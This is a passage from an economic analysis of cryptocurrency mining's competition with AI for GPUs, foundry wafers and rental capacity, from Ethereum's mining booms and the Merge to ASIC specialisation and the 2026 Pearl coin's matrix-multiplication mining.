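These coefficients are a poor guide to how much of the price rise miners caused, because both studies began after most of Ether's rise had taken place. Ether rose almost seventeenfold between mid-2020 and May 2021. With a coefficient of 0.31, that would multiply card prices by 2.4, which is close to the ratio of sale price to list price for three of Wilson's four cards. But that would mean the pandemic contributed almost nothing. With Japan's 0.60, card prices would have risen more than fivefold, which didn't happen.

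Cards were scarce before the miners arrived. The RTX 3080 sold out as soon as it went on sale in September 2020, while Ether's steep climb began in October and November. The price of the RTX 3090 also suggests demand from buyers other than miners, because it did not follow Ether's price but was still 54 per cent above list. Gamers who couldn't get a 3080 may have bought a 3090 instead, so miners could have raised its price indirectly.

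The prices of memory, voltage regulators and other components had also risen, by as much as 70 per cent since the start of 2021, according to Peddie. Tom's Hardware blamed factory closures and supply-chain interruptions caused by the pandemic. Peddie thought that people working from home could explain only some of the increase, and he mostly blamed the card shortage on miners, speculators and buying programs. Miners may also have helped raise component prices, because every card they bought needed memory chips.

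Tariffs had a smaller effect on prices. The United States charged a 25 per cent tariff on graphics cards from China from January 2021, after an exemption lapsed. The RX 6700 XT had a list price of $479, and its average price on Amazon over the following year was $998 in the United States, $1,133 in Germany and $880 in Japan. An American tariff cannot explain the high prices in Germany and Japan, even allowing for the sales tax they included.

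It may not make sense to split the increase into a mining share and a pandemic share. Miners in 2021 were buying when factories were already at their limit. This resembles the fixed-supply case in the first section's imaginary market, where the same purchase raised the price four times as much. The miners' purchases would have raised prices less with normal supply chains, and the shortage would have been milder without miners.

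The first boom is clearer evidence of mining's effect because there was no pandemic, although memory chips were also becoming more expensive in 2017. Cards became scarce and expensive when Ether's price rose, and piled up unsold when it fell. So mining can cause a shortage of gaming cards even without a pandemic.

### The Merge as a test in reverse

If mining had raised card prices, ending it should have lowered them. Prices did fall, but mostly before Ethereum's developers ended mining on the network on 15 September 2022. Gordon (2022) reports in *The crash in crypto prices may be good news* that an index of GPU prices dropped 40 per cent between December 2021 and April 2022, and that prices fell another 15 per cent in May, for a total fall of about half. TechCentral reported that the RTX 3080's price on eBay fell from $1,100 in late April to $793 two months later.

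Miners were still mining when this happened. Ethereum's hash rate on the eve of the Merge was only 19 per cent below its record, and Kharif and Pan found miners who were expanding because cards had become cheap. But the time an owner could expect to mine with a new card, which is T in Wilson's equation, had shortened. A buyer in June 2022 who thought the Merge would come in August could expect two months of income plus the card's resale price. Mark D'Aria, Bitpro's chief executive, expected cards to sell for much less after the Merge and planned to stop buying them within weeks.

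Ether's fall was not enough to explain the drop in card prices. Ether lost about 70 per cent between January and mid-June 2022. With a coefficient of 0.31, card prices would have fallen by about 31 per cent, but Kharif and Pan reported a fall of more than half. The rest could have come from the shrinking T, from recovering supply, or from gamers waiting for the new cards due later that year. GPU shipments were already 19 per cent lower than a year earlier. So the Merge supports the idea that mining held prices up, but nobody can tell from it how large the effect was, because several causes of the shortage faded in the same months.

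The machines themselves are easier to follow because every proof-of-work network's hash rate is public. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues measured how much of Ethereum's computing power moved to other coins in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023). Each coin has its own puzzle, and a card that makes 60 million guesses a second at one may make half or twice as many at another. The researchers therefore compared 12 popular cards on each puzzle and converted the hash rates into Ethereum's units.

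On the day of the Merge, at least 41 per cent of Ethereum's hash power moved to other networks, nearly two-thirds of it to Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot of Ethereum. The rewards on those networks had not grown, so earnings per unit of computation fell by 88 per cent, and most of the new miners left. By March 2023 at least 12 per cent of Ethereum's former hash power was still mining other coins. Some miners who stayed were betting on higher coin prices, and some used the machines to heat their homes.

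That leaves up to 88 per cent that stopped mining, the equivalent of nearly 13 million RTX 3060 Ti cards. Most of that capacity stopped within days, and the rest within half a year. Many of the cards were sold second-hand. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, switched theirs to AI and other heavy computing, and Kiffer and colleagues note that both reported major losses.

### Whether AI researchers went short

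The first boom affected scientists who relied on gaming cards. The clearest reports come from radio astronomy, which uses GPUs to process telescope signals. BBC News reported in February 2018 that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, which searches for signals from other civilisations, wanted to expand its work at two observatories and had the money for new cards, but couldn't find any to buy. Another radio telescope project with a Berkeley team found that the cards it needed had doubled in price, from about $500 to $1,000.

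University AI groups were exposed in the same way. Many trained their models on gaming cards, because a GeForce card at about $700 could do much of what a data-centre GPU did at about $10,000. A group with $5,600 could buy eight RTX 3080s at the list price but only three at the average resale price in Wilson's sample. Groups that already owned cards could keep using them, and some could borrow time on a university cluster. Nobody seems to have counted how many experiments AI researchers postponed or dropped in either boom, so the size of the harm is unknown.

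On 1 January 2018, Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce software to forbid the use of the cards in data centres, except for blockchain processing, according to the investors' complaint that Fletcher recounts. A mining company could therefore still run GeForce cards in a data centre, while a university that wanted to do so for AI was supposed to buy more expensive cards.

Companies at the frontier of AI mostly used the expensive kind of chip already, and there is little sign that miners affected its price. Amazon's cheapest cloud machine with a V100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, cost $3.06 an hour when it launched in October 2017, in the middle of the first boom. The listed price was the same at the end of the second. Miners had no reason to rent one, because a day's rent was $73, while an RTX 3080 earned $11.75 a day in September 2021, according to Wilson's data. The V100 would have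 had to mine about six times as fast as the 3080 to cover the rent, which it couldn't do. A listed price is imperfect evidence, because a cloud company that runs short may make customers wait instead of charging them more. But if miners had been competing for these chips, five years without a price increase would be surprising.

Nvidia's sales to data centres also suggest that miners were not taking chips from them. In March 2018 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on television that these sales were a multi-billion-dollar business that was doubling every year. The remark appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026). Huang was answering a question about the risks of cryptocurrency and had an interest in changing the subject, but his description broadly matches Nvidia's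 accounts. Data-centre revenue rose from $0.8 billion in the fiscal year before the first boom to $1.9 billion and $2.9 billion in the next two. It barely grew the year after that, when the miners had gone. If miners had been taking chips from data centres, revenue should have jumped when they left.

Sales jumped after the Merge, to $47.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains this much better than the end of mining does. AI companies spent 2023 waiting for H100s while millions of former mining cards were for sale, so those cards evidently did not meet their needs.

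### What the training-compute trend can show

Epoch AI tracks how many operations went into training notable AI models. In its data, the compute used to train the largest models grew by about four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024, with no visible slowdown during either mining boom. The larger boom, the largest in history, coincided almost exactly with one of the biggest increases in the scale of AI training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many, and OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, a month before the Merge.

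This rules out a large effect on the biggest projects. If miners had held the leading developers to the hardware they owned in 2020, GPT-4 could not have existed in 2022. But the trend can't rule out a moderate effect, because growth this fast hides losses. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and a sink permanently removes a fraction s of it, the curve keeps its slope and shifts to the right by

delay = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(4.5) years.

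Losing ten per cent of compute causes a delay of 26 days, losing a quarter causes one of ten weeks, and losing half causes one of about five and a half months. Models released in the same year often differ in training compute by a factor of ten or more, so nobody could see a 26-day shift in the plotted points, and even a ten-week shift would be hard to see.

The series also contains little information about the people most likely to have had too few graphics cards. The largest models in Epoch AI's data come from a few rich companies, and a university group that trained on three cards instead of eight would not appear among them. Developers can also keep their biggest model growing while they lose hardware by giving it a larger share of the chips they have and running fewer small experiments.

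An unbroken trend also doesn't show what would have happened without mining. Miners may have taken some hardware from AI developers while their spending helped fund better GPUs, as the LessWrong commenter suggested in 2021, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The prices of data-centre GPUs are better evidence, because a shortage caused by miners should have raised them directly. The steady cloud prices suggest that any such shortage was small.

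## Why mining hardware separates from AI hardware

Ethereum's miners could compete with gamers and researchers for hardware because they all used the same graphics cards. Bitcoin's miners had used graphics cards too, but they stopped for good about three years after the first GPU mining software appeared. If mining a coin is profitable enough to affect the hardware market, it is also profitable enough for somebody to design a chip that only mines that coin, and such a chip is useless for AI.

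### From general chips to ASICs

Bitcoin's puzzle has stayed the same since 2009 apart from its difficulty. For each guess, a miner runs part of the block through a hash function called SHA-256, then runs the result through it again. SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 rounds of additions and bit rearrangements. Each round uses the result of the one before, but no guess depends on any other, so a chip can work on as many guesses at once as it has circuits for.

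General-purpose chips mine inefficiently. Taylor (2017), a computer engineer at the University of Washington, points out that an ordinary processor (CPU) has extra circuitry for less regular programs, which wastes energy when it mines. A GPU has far more arithmetic units, but it still must fetch and decode instructions, and it has graphics circuits that miners don't need. A designer who knows the puzzle in advance can lay out its 64 rounds as a production line. While one guess is in the tenth round, the next is in the ninth, and the chip finishes one guess every clock cycle.

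Bitcoin miners went through four kinds of chip in four years. The table gives an example of each, followed by two later ASICs. The speed of the newest machine, the S23 Hyd, comes from ViaBTC's *Best Bitcoin Miners in 2026*, and the other speeds come from Taylor.

| Type of chip | First used to mine Bitcoin | Example | Guesses per second | Power | Joules per billion guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
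| CPU | January 2009 | Intel Core i7-990X | 33 million | 130 W | about 3,900 |
| GPU | September 2010 | AMD Radeon HD 7970 | 675 million | 200 W | 296 |
| FPGA | June 2011 | Board with four Xilinx chips | 860 million | 39 W | 45 |
| ASIC | January 2013 | ASICMiner USB stick | 330 million | 2.5 W | 7.6 |
| ASIC (2017) | | Bitmain Antminer S9 | 13.5 trillion | 1,323 W | 0.098 |
| ASIC (2026) | | Bitmain Antminer S23 Hyd | 580 trillion | 5,510 W | 0.0095 |

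An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange after buying it. Miners used FPGAs to get circuits arranged for mining without paying a factory to make a new chip. The FPGA board in the table cost $1,060, while the slightly slower AMD card cost $450, so an FPGA took a year or two to pay for itself in saved electricity. ASICs arrived before many miners had switched.

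Bitcoin's early adopters organised and financed the first ASIC industry themselves, without needing rich backers (Taylor, 2013, *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon*). In June 2012, Butterfly Labs took orders for machines that it said would earn 20 to 50 times as many coins per dollar as GPUs. ASICMiner, a Chinese rival, raised about $160,000 by selling shares online and had its chips running first. The largest fixed cost was the masks, the stencils that a factory uses to print a chip's circuits, for which Butterfly Labs paid about $500,000. That was less than a week of the Bitcoin network's rewards in early February 2013, when it was issuing 3,600 coins a day, worth about $77,000.

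Once ASICs exist, rising difficulty drives other chips out of mining. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the AMD card used $1.42 of electricity a day for each billion guesses per second, while ASICMiner's stick used 3.6 cents. ASIC owners kept adding machines long after daily revenue for that much computing had fallen below $1.42, the point at which GPU owners began losing money. Later ASICs made earlier ones unprofitable in the same way. Difficulty rose by an average of 13.7 per cent every two weeks between 2009 and 2017, according to Taylor, so a typical machine earned more than half of its lifetime coins in its first three months.

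The S23 now makes about 31,000 times as many guesses per joule (one watt for one second) as the AMD card. The AMD card makes 675 million guesses per second on 200 watts, or about 3.4 million per joule. The S23 makes 580 trillion per second on 5,510 watts, or about 105 billion per joule. The AMD card dates from 2012, but even a GPU with a hundred times its efficiency would be about 300 times less efficient than the S23, which is an ASIC. At the revenue that Belov reported for early December 2026, the AMD card would earn about a thousandth of a cent a day and use 24 cents of electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour.

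A mining network's hash rate can therefore make it seem to absorb far more compute than it does. Taylor calculated that by July 2017 Bitcoin's network was equivalent to 3.2 billion high-end GPUs. But the miners were running ASICs, so they had not taken 3.2 billion GPUs from other users. A million ASICs could reach a hash rate that all the available graphics cards together could not.

AI hardware has become specialised for the same reason. Taylor notes that designing a chip for a single kind of calculation saves money once that calculation takes up enough data-centre space, and gives Google's neural-network chips as an example. Those chips mostly multiply matrices (grids of numbers), as do the most valuable parts of Nvidia's AI accelerators. SHA-256 involves no matrix multiplication, so each industry's best chips are no good for the other's work.

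### Puzzles designed to resist ASICs

Many people in cryptocurrency disliked this outcome because it gave a few chip makers a lot of power over the ledger. Designers of later coins tried to write puzzles that would give ASICs little advantage.

Their main method was to make the puzzle memory-hard, so that a chip spends most of its time reading from a large memory instead of calculating. ASIC designers can strip out unneeded arithmetic circuits, but they have to buy memory chips from the same companies as everyone else. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) describes how Ethereum's puzzle, Ethash, does this. The miner first hashes the block header and an arbitrary number into 128 bytes of data, which determine where to read in a dataset of several gigabytes. The miner mixes in the data at that location and uses the result to choose the next location.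 After 64 steps, the miner condenses the result and compares it with the target.

Each guess therefore reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes, so the speed of a chip's memory limits how fast it can guess. Xing lists a mining card, Nvidia's CMP 170HX, that makes 164 million guesses a second. That requires reading 1,343 gigabytes a second, 90 per cent of the 1,493 that the card's memory can supply, so faster arithmetic would hardly help.

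Monero, a coin designed for private payments, first used a memory-hard puzzle called CryptoNight. ASICs for it appeared in early 2018, and in April the developers changed the puzzle, which made those machines useless for mining Monero. They planned to keep changing it about twice a year so that no one would have time to design and sell a new chip. But they soon suspected that people were secretly mining with new ASICs, and every change required all users to update their software.

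In November 2019 Monero switched to RandomX, which generates a random program for each guess, with branches, floating-point arithmetic and frequent use of a small fast memory. A chip that runs arbitrary programs well is more or less a CPU, so an ASIC designer can leave out little of a CPU's circuitry.

| Puzzle and main coin | Start | First ASICs on sale | General chips it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
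| SHA-256, Bitcoin | January 2009 | January 2013 | CPUs, then GPUs |
| Scrypt, Litecoin | October 2011 | Early 2014 | GPUs |
| CryptoNight, Monero | April 2014 | March 2018 | CPUs and GPUs |
| Ethash, Ethereum | July 2015 | April 2018 | GPUs with fast memory |
| Equihash, Zcash | October 2016 | May 2018 | GPUs |
| RandomX, Monero | November 2019 | September 2023 | CPUs |

None of these puzzles resisted ASICs for much more than four years. Koinly's *10 Best Bitcoin Mining Machines in 2026* recommends three dedicated machines for mining other coins, which together cover Scrypt, Equihash and RandomX.

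How much an ASIC improves on general-purpose hardware matters more than when the first one appears. Bitmain's best Ethash machine, the E9 of 2022, made about 1.25 million guesses per joule, compared with about half a million for a well-tuned RTX 3060 Ti. That advantage of two or three times was too small to drive out GPUs, which still did most of Ethereum's mining when mining ended. The first specialized machine for RandomX was about as efficient as a good desktop CPU.

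Ethash mining may have stayed largely on GPUs partly because Ethereum's developers had been promising to end mining since the start. A company that spent two years designing an Ethash chip risked finishing it just as the Merge ended mining. A coin that paid miners as much as Ethereum did, with no plan to end mining, would have given chip designers a stronger incentive, and its miners might have left GPUs sooner.

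### Resisting ASICs without using AI accelerators

A mining puzzle can resist ASICs without diverting hardware from AI developers. RandomX is the clearest example. Its miners use CPUs, and AI data centres need only a few CPUs for each group of accelerators.

Ethash could run on an AI accelerator, but miners could get the same speed from gaming cards for much less money. An H100 reads its memory at about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which is enough for at most 409 million guesses a second. Seven RTX 3060 Ti gaming cards make 420 million. They would cost $2,800 at list price, or $7,200 at the average resale price that Wilson found in the summer of 2021. Voltage Park paid about $21,000 for each H100. Most of that price is for matrix arithmetic, large memory and fast connections to other chips, while Ethash benefits only from the speed of the memory.

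Raising a coin's price doesn't on its own move miners to AI accelerators. It lets them pay more for every kind of chip, but they still buy the one that makes the most guesses for the money. They would buy accelerators only if cheaper cards came to cost about as much per guess. To make miners want accelerators directly, a coin needs a puzzle made of the matrix multiplication that accelerators are built for.

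### How Nvidia divided the market

Chip makers also influence which hardware a sink can get, because they sell similar chips to different customers at different prices. Nvidia's licence of January 2018 pushed companies that wanted GPUs for AI in data centres towards the expensive versions, but made an exception for blockchain processing. Miners would never have paid $10,000 for a card, so Nvidia had no such reason to exclude them, and the exception kept them as customers for the cheap versions.

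In the second boom, Nvidia also tried to separate miners from gamers. It launched the RTX 3060 in February 2021 with software that detected Ethereum mining and halved the card's hash rate. A month later it accidentally released a test version of its driver without the limit. In May it began to sell limited versions of the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080. Independent programmers found ways to recover about 70 per cent of the limited cards' full speed that summer, and all of it by May 2022.

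Nvidia also offered miners a separate line of cards, the CMP series, which had no display outputs. It had sold mining-only cards since June 2017, but now promoted them as a way to leave GeForce cards for gamers. CMP revenue in the four quarters of fiscal 2022, which ran from February 2021 to January 2022, was $155 million, $266 million, $105 million and $24 million. The total of $550 million was about four per cent of the $15 billion that Bitpro estimated Ethereum miners spent on GPUs over the whole boom.

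Ether's price peaked for that boom in November 2021, in the quarter when CMP sales were lowest. Miners had plenty of money for cards but evidently preferred other ones. A miner can sell a used GeForce card to a gamer, while a CMP card is worth little once mining stops. CMP cards weren't cheap enough to make up for that. The 170HX cost about $4,500, according to Xing, or $27 per million guesses a second, compared with $17 for a 3060 Ti at its inflated resale price. Nvidia may also have made fewer CMP cards as the Merge approached, so weak demand may not fully explain the decline in sales.

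The 170HX was the only mining card that used an AI accelerator's parts. Xing notes that it has high-bandwidth memory and the same core architecture as the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. Nvidia doesn't publish sales for each model, so Xing assumed several ways of dividing the $550 million among the five CMP models and estimated that Nvidia sold 12,000 to 37,000 170HX cards. At $4,500 each, they would have brought in $55 million to $165 million, or 0.5 to 1.6 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year. The loss to AI was probably smaller than these figures. The 170HX has only 70 working processor blocks, compared with 108 in the A100, so Nvidia may have made it from chips too defective to sell as A100s.

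Most of the graphics cards that miners bought in that boom used processors from a different foundry than the A100. Samsung made the processors for Nvidia's RTX 30 series, while Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made the A100. A miner who bought an RTX 3080 was competing with gamers for Samsung's capacity.

### Competition for wafers

Mining ASICs can still compete with AI chips for foundry capacity, because the companies that design them rely on foundries for manufacturing. In 2017, TSMC made chips for both Bitmain and Nvidia on closely related production lines.

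Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. In 2017 TSMC's newest process was 10 nanometres, used mostly for smartphone chips, but miners wanted the older 16-nanometre process. In TSMC's *Q3 FY2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017), executives described a surge in demand from cryptocurrency mining and said the 16-nanometre lines were running at a very high rate. Three months later, TSMC's *Q4 2017 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2018) included a presentation on CoWoS, the packaging method that puts memory beside an AI processor. Most chips that used CoWoS were also made on the 16-nanometre process.

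An analyst on the second call recalled that TSMC had put its mining revenue for the third quarter of 2017 at $350 million to $400 million. That was between four and five per cent of the company's total revenue of about $8.3 billion. *TSMC* (De Maesschalck, 2018) reports that Bitmain alone accounted for three to five per cent of TSMC's revenue, about the same share as Nvidia. Bitmain had about three quarters of the market for mining machines, according to *Bitmain Becomes China's Third Crypto Rig Maker to File for Hong Kong* (Liao, 2018), so it probably accounted for most of TSMC's mining revenue.

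Miners took a larger share of the production lines that AI chips used. TSMC earned 24 per cent of its wafer revenue from its 16- and 20-nanometre processes that quarter. If all the mining chips were made on those processes, miners took nearly a fifth of their capacity by value. That is the largest known share that mining ASICs have taken of a process AI also needed. TSMC declined to give a figure for later quarters, and its chairman, Morris Chang, said it would not add capacity specifically for miners.

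Bitmain's accounts allow a rough check of its share of TSMC's revenue. Bitmain had revenue of $2.52 billion in 2017 and a gross profit of $1.21 billion, according to CoinDesk (2018), so its products cost it about $1.3 billion. CoinDesk's *Chip Maker TSMC Reports 'Big Drop' in Crypto Mining Revenue* (2019) says that TSMC provided nearly 60 per cent of Bitmain's chip supply. If 60 per cent of all Bitmain's product costs went to TSMC, that would be about $780 million, or 2.4 per cent of TSMC's 2017 revenue of $32.1 billion (Feldman, *TSMC Expects Fastest Growth in HPC Silicon*, 2018). The same calculation for the first half of 2018 gives about $1.1 billion, or close to seven per cent. Including fans, circuit boards and assembly inflates these estimates, but they also leave out what Bitmain was paying for future wafers.

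Some of those wafers were never used for mining. Bitmain ordered heavily in early 2018 because it expected coin prices to keep rising, and several of its new chips failed. BitMEX Research's *Unboxing Bitmain’s IPO (Part 2)* (2018) adds up $493 million of write-downs on inventory and advance payments to TSMC over 18 months. A discarded chip adds as much to a chip shortage as one that mines, so a coin boom can absorb more foundry output than the network's hash rate would suggest, at least until the chip designer runs out of money.

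TSMC's mining boom was short. Finance Magnates' *Taiwan’s Semiconductor Giant Set to Make Profits from Crypto Mining* reported that TSMC was aiming to get up to ten per cent of its 2018 revenue from cryptocurrency. But CoinDesk reported that TSMC's high-performance computing business, which covers AI and mining, shrank that year and would have grown slightly if mining were excluded.

TSMC doesn't seem to have published a mining share for 2021, but Budish's figure of $10 billion for Bitcoin's specialised hardware allows a rough estimate. If miners replaced a third of that hardware in 2021 and foundries received half of the purchase price, foundries would have received about $1.7 billion, or three per cent of TSMC's 2021 revenue of $57 billion. Mining's true share of TSMC's revenue was probably lower because Samsung made chips for MicroBT, Bitmain's main rival.

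The share must be even smaller today. TSMC's revenue grew to about $122 billion in 2025, while Bitcoin miners now have at most about $1 billion a year to spend on new ASICs after paying for power. If all of that went to TSMC, it would be less than one per cent of the company's revenue. Even the whole year's mining reward of $9.6 billion, with nothing spent on electricity, would be only eight per cent.

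Mining chips may take a larger share of the newest processes, since miners care so much about efficiency. Samsung's first 3-nanometre chips, in 2022, reportedly went to a designer of mining ASICs. Such chips suit a new process with many defects because they repeat one small circuit many times, and a chip with a few broken copies still works. But a foundry would struggle to make large AI processors on a process with that many defects, so AI developers lose little when it sells the early wafers to miners as a test.

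AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, not just wafers. A Bitcoin ASIC needs no high-bandwidth memory, because each guess involves so little data, and it needs little advanced packaging. Bitmain's S9, for example, has 189 small chips on ordinary circuit boards. Suppose that packaging plants can finish 100,000 accelerators a month and foundries have enough wafers for 120,000. A mining company could then buy a sixth of the wafers without reducing the supply of AI accelerators. It would reduce the supply only if it bought more than that, or if the packaging plants expanded and wafers became the bottleneck.

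## Pearl, the coin mined with AI arithmetic

Pearl is a cryptocurrency whose miners multiply matrices, the calculation that AI accelerators do best. Pearl Research Labs launched it on 27 April 2026. It is the closest thing yet to a compute sink that runs on AI hardware. The company's chief executive, Omri Weinstein, is one of the computer scientists who invented the mining puzzle, as Philpot reports in *Pearl (PRL)* (2026).

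The coin, PRL, rose from $0.30 on 22 May to about $1.70 six days later, and people rushed to mine it. A website that tracks mining income listed Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card as earning about $33.80 a day, then $17.19 as more miners joined, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026).

### How the puzzle works

Proof of useful work is hard to design because miners choose their own problems. If a coin rewarded any finished calculation, miners would submit the easiest one they could find. If it asked for a useful calculation followed by ordinary hashing, cheats would skip the calculation and only hash. Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, propose a protocol called cuPOW that draws the lottery ticket from the multiplication itself. For two square matrices it works like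 this:

1. **Commit.** The miner picks two matrices, A and B, and hashes them together with a fresh public number that nobody could know in advance.
2. **Add noise.** The hash determines two noise matrices, E and F, which the miner adds to A and B. Changing A or B changes the noise, so the miner can't prepare an easy case beforehand.
3. **Multiply.** The miner computes (A + E)(B + F) in small square tiles, keeping a running total for each tile.
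4. **Hash.** The miner hashes the running totals.
5. **Check.** If the hash is below the network's target, the miner wins the block.
6. **Remove the noise.** The miner subtracts AF + E(B + F) from the result, which leaves the product AB.

The last step would normally take two more full matrix multiplications. It takes much less work here because each noise matrix is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the main multiplication involves a trillion multiplications of individual numbers. If the narrow matrices are 100 numbers wide, making and removing the noise adds about 60 billion, or six per cent. This overhead shrinks as the matrices get larger. Miners can also hash each running total separately, which gives them a million tickets from one matrix multiplication of this size.

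Because the noise takes so little compute, it could have let miners cheat. If a miner submits two matrices of zeros, only E times F is left to compute, and a shortcut gives that product with about one per cent of the full work. To prevent this, cuPOW hashes the running totals instead of the final answer. Each tile of noise looks random on its own, and Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that nobody can compute all the totals much faster than by doing the full multiplication. If they are right, multiplying zeros takes about as much work as multiplying the weights of a language model.

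That makes the lottery fair, but useless matrices win as often as useful ones. According to *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026), Pearl's software checks that the entries are whole numbers from −64 to 64, that the arithmetic is right, and that the hash meets the target. It does not check where the matrices came from. Pearl's reference code fills them with random numbers. Suprnova, a mining pool (a group of miners who combine their machines and share the rewards), tells its members that a miner "samples a random" matrix problem.

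Basu found that if Pearl used a simple test to reject matrices that don't look like part of an AI model, miners could still pass it with random numbers. Model weights cluster around zero, so the test could catch evenly spread random numbers, but a miner could draw numbers from a bell curve instead with almost no extra work.

### What Pearl's miners were running

Basu, a researcher in India, studied the Pearl network at the end of May and in June 2026. Its hash rate was about 24 exahashes a second (EH/s), which Basu estimated was equivalent to 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards drawing 112 megawatts. An H100 runs at roughly 600 terahashes a second (TH/s), so about 40,000 of them would match the network, or about 0.1 per cent of the world's AI compute.

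To see what miners were running, Basu examined alpha-miner, a popular mining program. Its file contained thousands of mining-related text strings and none from the common tools for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The program used about three gigabytes of a card's memory, while a language model of the relevant size would need 16 to 40. Basu also wrote a miner that used only random matrices, and a pool accepted all 44 results the miner submitted. Of those, 41 came from an AMD MI300X, an AI accelerator that competes with Nvidia's H100, so the puzzle isn't tied to Nvidia hardware.

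Basu concludes that the network produced "zero useful AI computation". The evidence is good for alpha-miner but thinner for the rest of the network. Basu sampled 8,012 workers, the machines connected to a mining pool, from AlphaPool, which had 21 per cent of the network's hash rate. The sample covered only that pool's 15 largest miners. Based on the speed ranges in Basu's table, those workers had a combined hash rate of about 1.2 EH/s, or five per cent of the network's total.

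Only 3.6 per cent of the workers ran at least as fast as an H100, but they supplied about 15 per cent of the sample's hash rate. The share on the whole network may have been higher. AlphaPool caters to gaming cards and tells H100 owners that Pearl's reference software is more efficient for them, while Pearl's official pool accepts only H100s and H200s, according to Philpot. But the 15 per cent figure may also be too high, because Basu guessed each machine's type from its speed, and a computer with several gaming cards could be mistaken for one with an H100.

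### What mining did to rental prices

Many miners rented their cards, which put them in direct competition with AI users. Basu followed prices on vast.ai, a marketplace where people rent out GPUs. After alpha-miner's public release on 15 May, the average price of budget cards was 38 per cent higher than before Pearl, and the share of them in use had risen from 57 to 94 per cent. One miner in an online video had moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl.

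AI demand was also rising, so Basu tried to separate its effect from Pearl's with a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in a similar affected one. Basu used data-centre GPUs as the unaffected group. Their prices rose 15 per cent, so the estimate attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl.

Data-centre GPUs are a poor comparison group because people mined on them too. An H100 earned 2.15 PRL an hour by Basu's own figures. Even after a correction for the number of blocks, explained below, that was worth about $2.90 at the coin's peak, twice the cheapest H100 rent on vast.ai. Miners could therefore outbid some AI users for accelerators for a few days in late May. If they also raised H100 prices, the estimate of 23 points is too low.

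The estimate could also be too high. H100 rents had already risen 40 per cent by early April, before Pearl launched, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. AI users who found H100s too expensive may have moved to gaming cards a few weeks later, which would have pushed up prices for budget cards even without mining.

Basu also puts Pearl's launch in March, more than a month too early. Basu says the launch gradually raised the RTX 3090's utilisation from 57 to 77 per cent, and alpha-miner's release then raised it above 95. If the first increase began in March, at least some of it happened before the network existed. The timing of the second increase is better evidence of Pearl's effect. The median rental price of an RTX 3090 had been flat for six months, then rose from 14.5 to 27.6 cents an hour in two weeks. (Another table in the study shows the same card's price rising by only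 31 per cent.) At the coin's peak, the card could earn more than 35 cents an hour from mining, so miners had reason to pay the higher rent.

The study calls the market's response "near-unit elasticity" because utilisation rose by 37 percentage points and prices by 38 per cent. But elasticity compares percentage changes, and going from 57 to 94 per cent utilisation means that the number of cards in use rose by 65 per cent. The elasticity is therefore between 1.5 and 1.7, depending on the base for the percentages. The extra supply came from idle cards, and at 94 per cent utilisation few are left, so another wave of miners would raise prices faster.

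Vast.ai had about 2,000 budget machines. Users rented about 1,140 of them before the rush and 1,880 after it, so miners could have taken all of the extra 740 from idle machines without any researcher giving one up. The higher price probably drove some people away, but Basu didn't count them. If demand had the elasticity of 0.5 assumed for the first section's imaginary market, a 38 per cent price rise would have made other users give up about 170 machines. Miners would then have held about 910, and AI users and others would have lost roughly one machine for every five that miners took.

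Basu puts the cost to renters at $600,000 a year, which is 23 per cent of the rent on 2,000 machines running all year at 15 cents an hour. Most of this is money that renters paid to card owners, although Basu calls it a deadweight loss, meaning value that nobody receives. The real waste is the electricity, which costs about $49 million a year for 112 megawatts at five cents per kilowatt-hour.

### How much miners earned

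Basu estimated that the network paid miners $1.63 million a day, based on 800 blocks of 2,674 PRL at $0.76 per PRL. At Pearl's target of one block every 194 seconds, or 445 a day, the total would be only $0.90 million. The actual total lies between the two, because new machines arrived faster than the difficulty adjusted and blocks came early. Kryptex (2026), another mining pool, listed a block every 136 seconds on 3 June, or 635 a day. The block numbers in MiningBoard's *PRL Difficulty* for 2 June and *Pearl PRL* for 8 June give an average of 564 a day over that period.

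At Kryptex's rate, miners earned $1.28 million a day, about a fifth less than Basu calculated. Basu assumed they rented every card at 20 cents an hour, put their costs at $1.54 million a day, and concluded they were roughly breaking even. With the lower revenue, anyone paying that rent was losing money.

Other parts of the study use a coin price of $0.21, at which mining on an RTX 3090 loses 72 per cent of the card's rent instead of one per cent. Basu may have looked up the wrong coin, since Philpot warns that the top result for "PRL" on the big price sites is a different coin.

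### Price and hash rate since June

The coin kept falling until August and then recovered strongly. The first row of the table comes from Kryptex, and the others come from MiningBoard, a website that tracks mining income. MiningBoard's *Pearl Mining Hardware* supplies the data for 22 June, *Price vs Profitability* the data for August, and *Pearl Mining Calculator* and the site's page on the puzzle the data for November.

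| Date (2026) | Price of PRL | Hash rate | H100s needed to match it | Miners' revenue per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | $0.76 | 26.7 EH/s | 45,000 | $1.28 million |
| 22 June | $0.56 | 29.1 EH/s | 49,000 | $0.66 million |
| Early August | $0.27 | 25.6 EH/s | 43,000 | $0.30 million |
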